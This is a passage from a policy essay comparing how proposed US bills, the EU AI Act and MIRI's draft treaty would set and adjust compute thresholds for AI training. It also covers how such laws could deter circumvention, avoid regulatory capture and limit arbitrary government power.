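Congress could not copy the European procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress can require a full joint resolution, as Hawley and Blumenthal do, or it can let officials make the change on their own. It can give officials that power even when violators may go to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug, because Congress had set out the factors the attorney general must consider.

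Only part of the Sanders–Casar bill would still apply to developers who used the new method. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would start immediately, and that developers and sellers of advanced AI would later have to obtain a federal charter. Developers using the new method would fall below the pause's threshold, but the permanent ban and the list of precursors would still apply to them, because neither depends on compute. According to Common Dreams, Casar said that the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself, so a company whose own AI had invented the new method might already have broken the law.

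Neither the sponsors' summary nor press accounts describe a procedure for changing the 10²⁵ figure. The end of the pause is also uncertain because it depends on staffing the new department, which can take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A president could also lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them with people from the industry.

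MIRI's draft allows the fastest response on paper. Above 10²² operations, developers may use only approved techniques, so the new method would be illegal at that scale as soon as it was invented. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the compute limits the same day if waiting posed a security risk. The technical body could also order a pause in a whole class of training runs that showed worrying abilities. An emergency limit expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either could end the limit by refusing approval.

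To keep pace with a hundredfold improvement, the technical body would have to lower the monitoring threshold from 10²² operations to 10²⁰. At the speed assumed earlier, the 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored would finish a run of that size in about three and a half hours. Officials could announce the new threshold immediately, but they could not enforce it until they found thousands of small clusters.

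The table compares the four versions.

| Version | First response to the new method | Lasting change to the threshold | Provision against evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None until Congress acts | Rule from the energy secretary, then a joint resolution | None |
| EU AI Act | Designation of a single model | Delegated act, subject to objection for three to six months | No general clause, though compute adds up across training runs |
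| Sanders–Casar bill | Immediate for systems with a listed precursor | No published procedure | Penalties for circumvention |
| MIRI's draft | Immediate above 10²² operations | Approval by the United States and China within 30 days | Bans on splitting up or hiding chips |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that countries can agree to tighten a treaty's limits quickly. If members fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the treaty's lists. The change binds every member, including those who voted against it, and takes effect after about six months. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because each country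 has to ratify the amendment.

American courts might not enforce a limit that an international official had changed. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were political commitments rather than law that judges could apply. Congress would have to give an American official the power to adopt each new limit.

### Clauses against circumvention

Some evasive tactics are predictable enough to name. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, to prevent anyone from using an old model as the starting point for a much larger one. It counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by using less precise arithmetic. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are linked by a fast enough connection, or work on the same task. Owners may not rotate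 chips between sites to avoid monitoring, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, has a similar clause. The Act covers companies based partly on how many users they have, and they may not split up their services to stay below the thresholds.

American banking law makes this kind of splitting a crime. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers may not break up a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks to pay a $160,000 debt to a Nevada casino. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. An AI law could avoid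 the need for a similar amendment by stating from the start what a developer must know to be convicted.

Legislators cannot name tactics that nobody has thought of yet, so tax law also includes *general anti-avoidance rules*. American courts developed one from *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it a few days later. Every step followed the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court made her pay the tax because the second company had no business purpose.

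Britain enacted a general rule against abusive tax arrangements in 2013. It applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", so it doesn't cover a scheme if reasonable people could disagree about it. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the rule. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme for paying company directors in gold bullion.

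Under a tax anti-avoidance rule, the taxpayer normally owes what would have been due without the scheme. An AI law could use the same remedy. If a company split one training run into ten to stay below the threshold, officials would treat the ten as one run and examine the model. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone had committed a crime.

A purpose test is harder to apply when a company develops a method that needs less computing, because every developer wants to save money whether or not a ban exists. An anti-avoidance rule could catch a company that split its records for no technical reason, but not one that learned to train models with less computing. Only a change to the trigger would cover the second company.

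The Sanders–Casar summary included penalties for circumvention, and the bill as introduced keeps them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A prison term for circumvention would be much harsher than the British tax rule, which since 2016 has added a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake. It would also be open to the same vagueness challenge as a broad criminal ban. Congress could reduce that risk by reserving prison for people who hide a project or lie about it and applying the tax rule's remedy to everyone else.

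### Penalties that companies cannot budget for

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. If a forbidden model would earn $10 billion and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching the company, the fine has to be more than $50 billion ($10 billion ÷ 0.2). Many developers could not pay that, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, raising it further does not deter it any more.

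This is the argument for prison terms and dissolution. The Sanders and Casar summary compares the bill's 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company dissolved under the bill would also lose its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Dissolution is difficult to use against a company that also has other businesses. If a court dissolved Google's parent company over one AI model, it would also close a search engine and an email service that billions of people use. If Congress created federal AI charters, revoking the company's charter would end its AI work without closing its other businesses.

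The case of Arthur Andersen shows what can happen if the court is wrong. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees left. In 2005, when almost nothing remained of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not properly explained to the jury what knowledge of wrongdoing the law required.

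A penalty as severe as dissolution would also discourage a company from reporting that it had accidentally crossed the line. The US Justice Department gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which makes every member worry that another will confess first. An AI law could similarly spare a developer that promptly stopped and reported itself, and reserve dissolution for those that carried on.

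### Capture and lobbying

Companies restricted by a threshold have a reason to influence the body that can change it. This can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on company employees, because the people who best understand a leading model usually work for the company that built it, and the agency could not match their pay.

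Companies can influence even a fixed threshold when the legislature chooses the number. Persuading Congress once may even be easier for them than persuading it every year. But yearly decisions could also favor companies, since they have more money and patience than most of their opponents, who may not take part each time.

MIRI proposes giving the power to rivals, so that American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a larger training run. This works as long as each country distrusts the other more than it wants to help its own companies. A national agency could get some of the same effect from a separate scientific panel that can demand an investigation, like the European one.

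Lobbyists can also weaken a threshold gradually, through small exceptions that each seem reasonable. Legislators can guard against this by making the threshold easier to tighten than to loosen. American law, for example, forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances after issuing it. The department tried to relax a new standard for air conditioners in 2002, and a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004.

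An AI law could let officials lower a compute limit on their own but require a vote of the legislature to raise it. If officials set the limit too low by mistake, it would stay there until the legislature found time to correct it. In the invented example, that trade-off is worthwhile if k is 100 but not if k is 6. MIRI's draft comes close to this rule, but its emergency reductions lapse unless both powers approve them. Keeping a reduction in force until both agreed to cancel it would make it harder to undo, but each country would then have to trust the technical body much more.

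### Arbitrary power

Critics on the right worry more that an agency would be too strong than too weak. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to a cabinet-level department that would decide which systems may proceed, review models and order developers to remove features. It warns that the process could become political. The president chooses the head of a cabinet department and can dismiss that person at any time, so an administration could approve its supporters' models and delay those of its critics.

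Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their agreement, which include tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored sites. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That reply will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is close, since they see only the new government powers. Their proposals for narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries are more widely useful.

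Ordinary administrative law can provide more protection. Besides confining the agency to one narrow question, the statute can require it to publish its reasons, and developers can appeal to a court. According to the bill's summary, the advisory board its sponsors propose would only give advice. Congress could reduce the president's influence by requiring the department to publish the board's advice and explain any decision that departs from it.

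These safeguards take time, and a court could suspend an urgent decision while it heard an appeal. The temporary drug bans upheld in *Touby* offer a compromise. The government can impose one after 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years, and can be extended for a third, while officials decide whether to make it permanent. A company cannot challenge the temporary ban separately in court, but it can challenge the permanent one and can defend itself if prosecuted. A similar AI order would let officials act before they were certain, and would expire if they didn't find the evidence to make it permanent.

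### Lawful developers

Changeable thresholds also make planning difficult for companies that want to obey the law. A company may spend a year and hundreds of millions of dollars preparing a training run, only for officials to lower the limit a week before the run starts. If this happens often, investors will avoid even harmless projects.

An AI agency could help companies by ruling in advance on whether a planned training run is legal. American taxpayers can already describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service and get a written answer about how the law applies to it. The answer protects them only if their description was accurate, and nobody else can rely on it. Publishing rulings on training runs would also help company lawyers look for gaps in the law, since they would study the rulings to find grey areas, as Hernandez predicts in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban”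 by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. The rulings would be a less reliable guide to those gaps if each one applied only to the company that asked for it.

Transitional rules for training runs already under way when a limit changes are harder to write. Officials could let developers finish these runs, but developers would then rush to start new ones as soon as a change seemed likely. Officials could instead stop the runs and pay compensation, which would be expensive but would spare developers the cost of a danger they could not have foreseen. A third option is to let a run continue under close monitoring, with an inspector who can halt it.

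Some uncertainty will remain, mostly for the companies closest to the legal limit. According to Roll Call, Casar dismissed relying on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works that way. Drug companies already spend years on medicines that regulators may reject, partly because an approved medicine can be very profitable. A laboratory working just below the limit would take a similar risk, but if its system turned out to be too capable, no further evidence of its usefulness would make it legal to sell.
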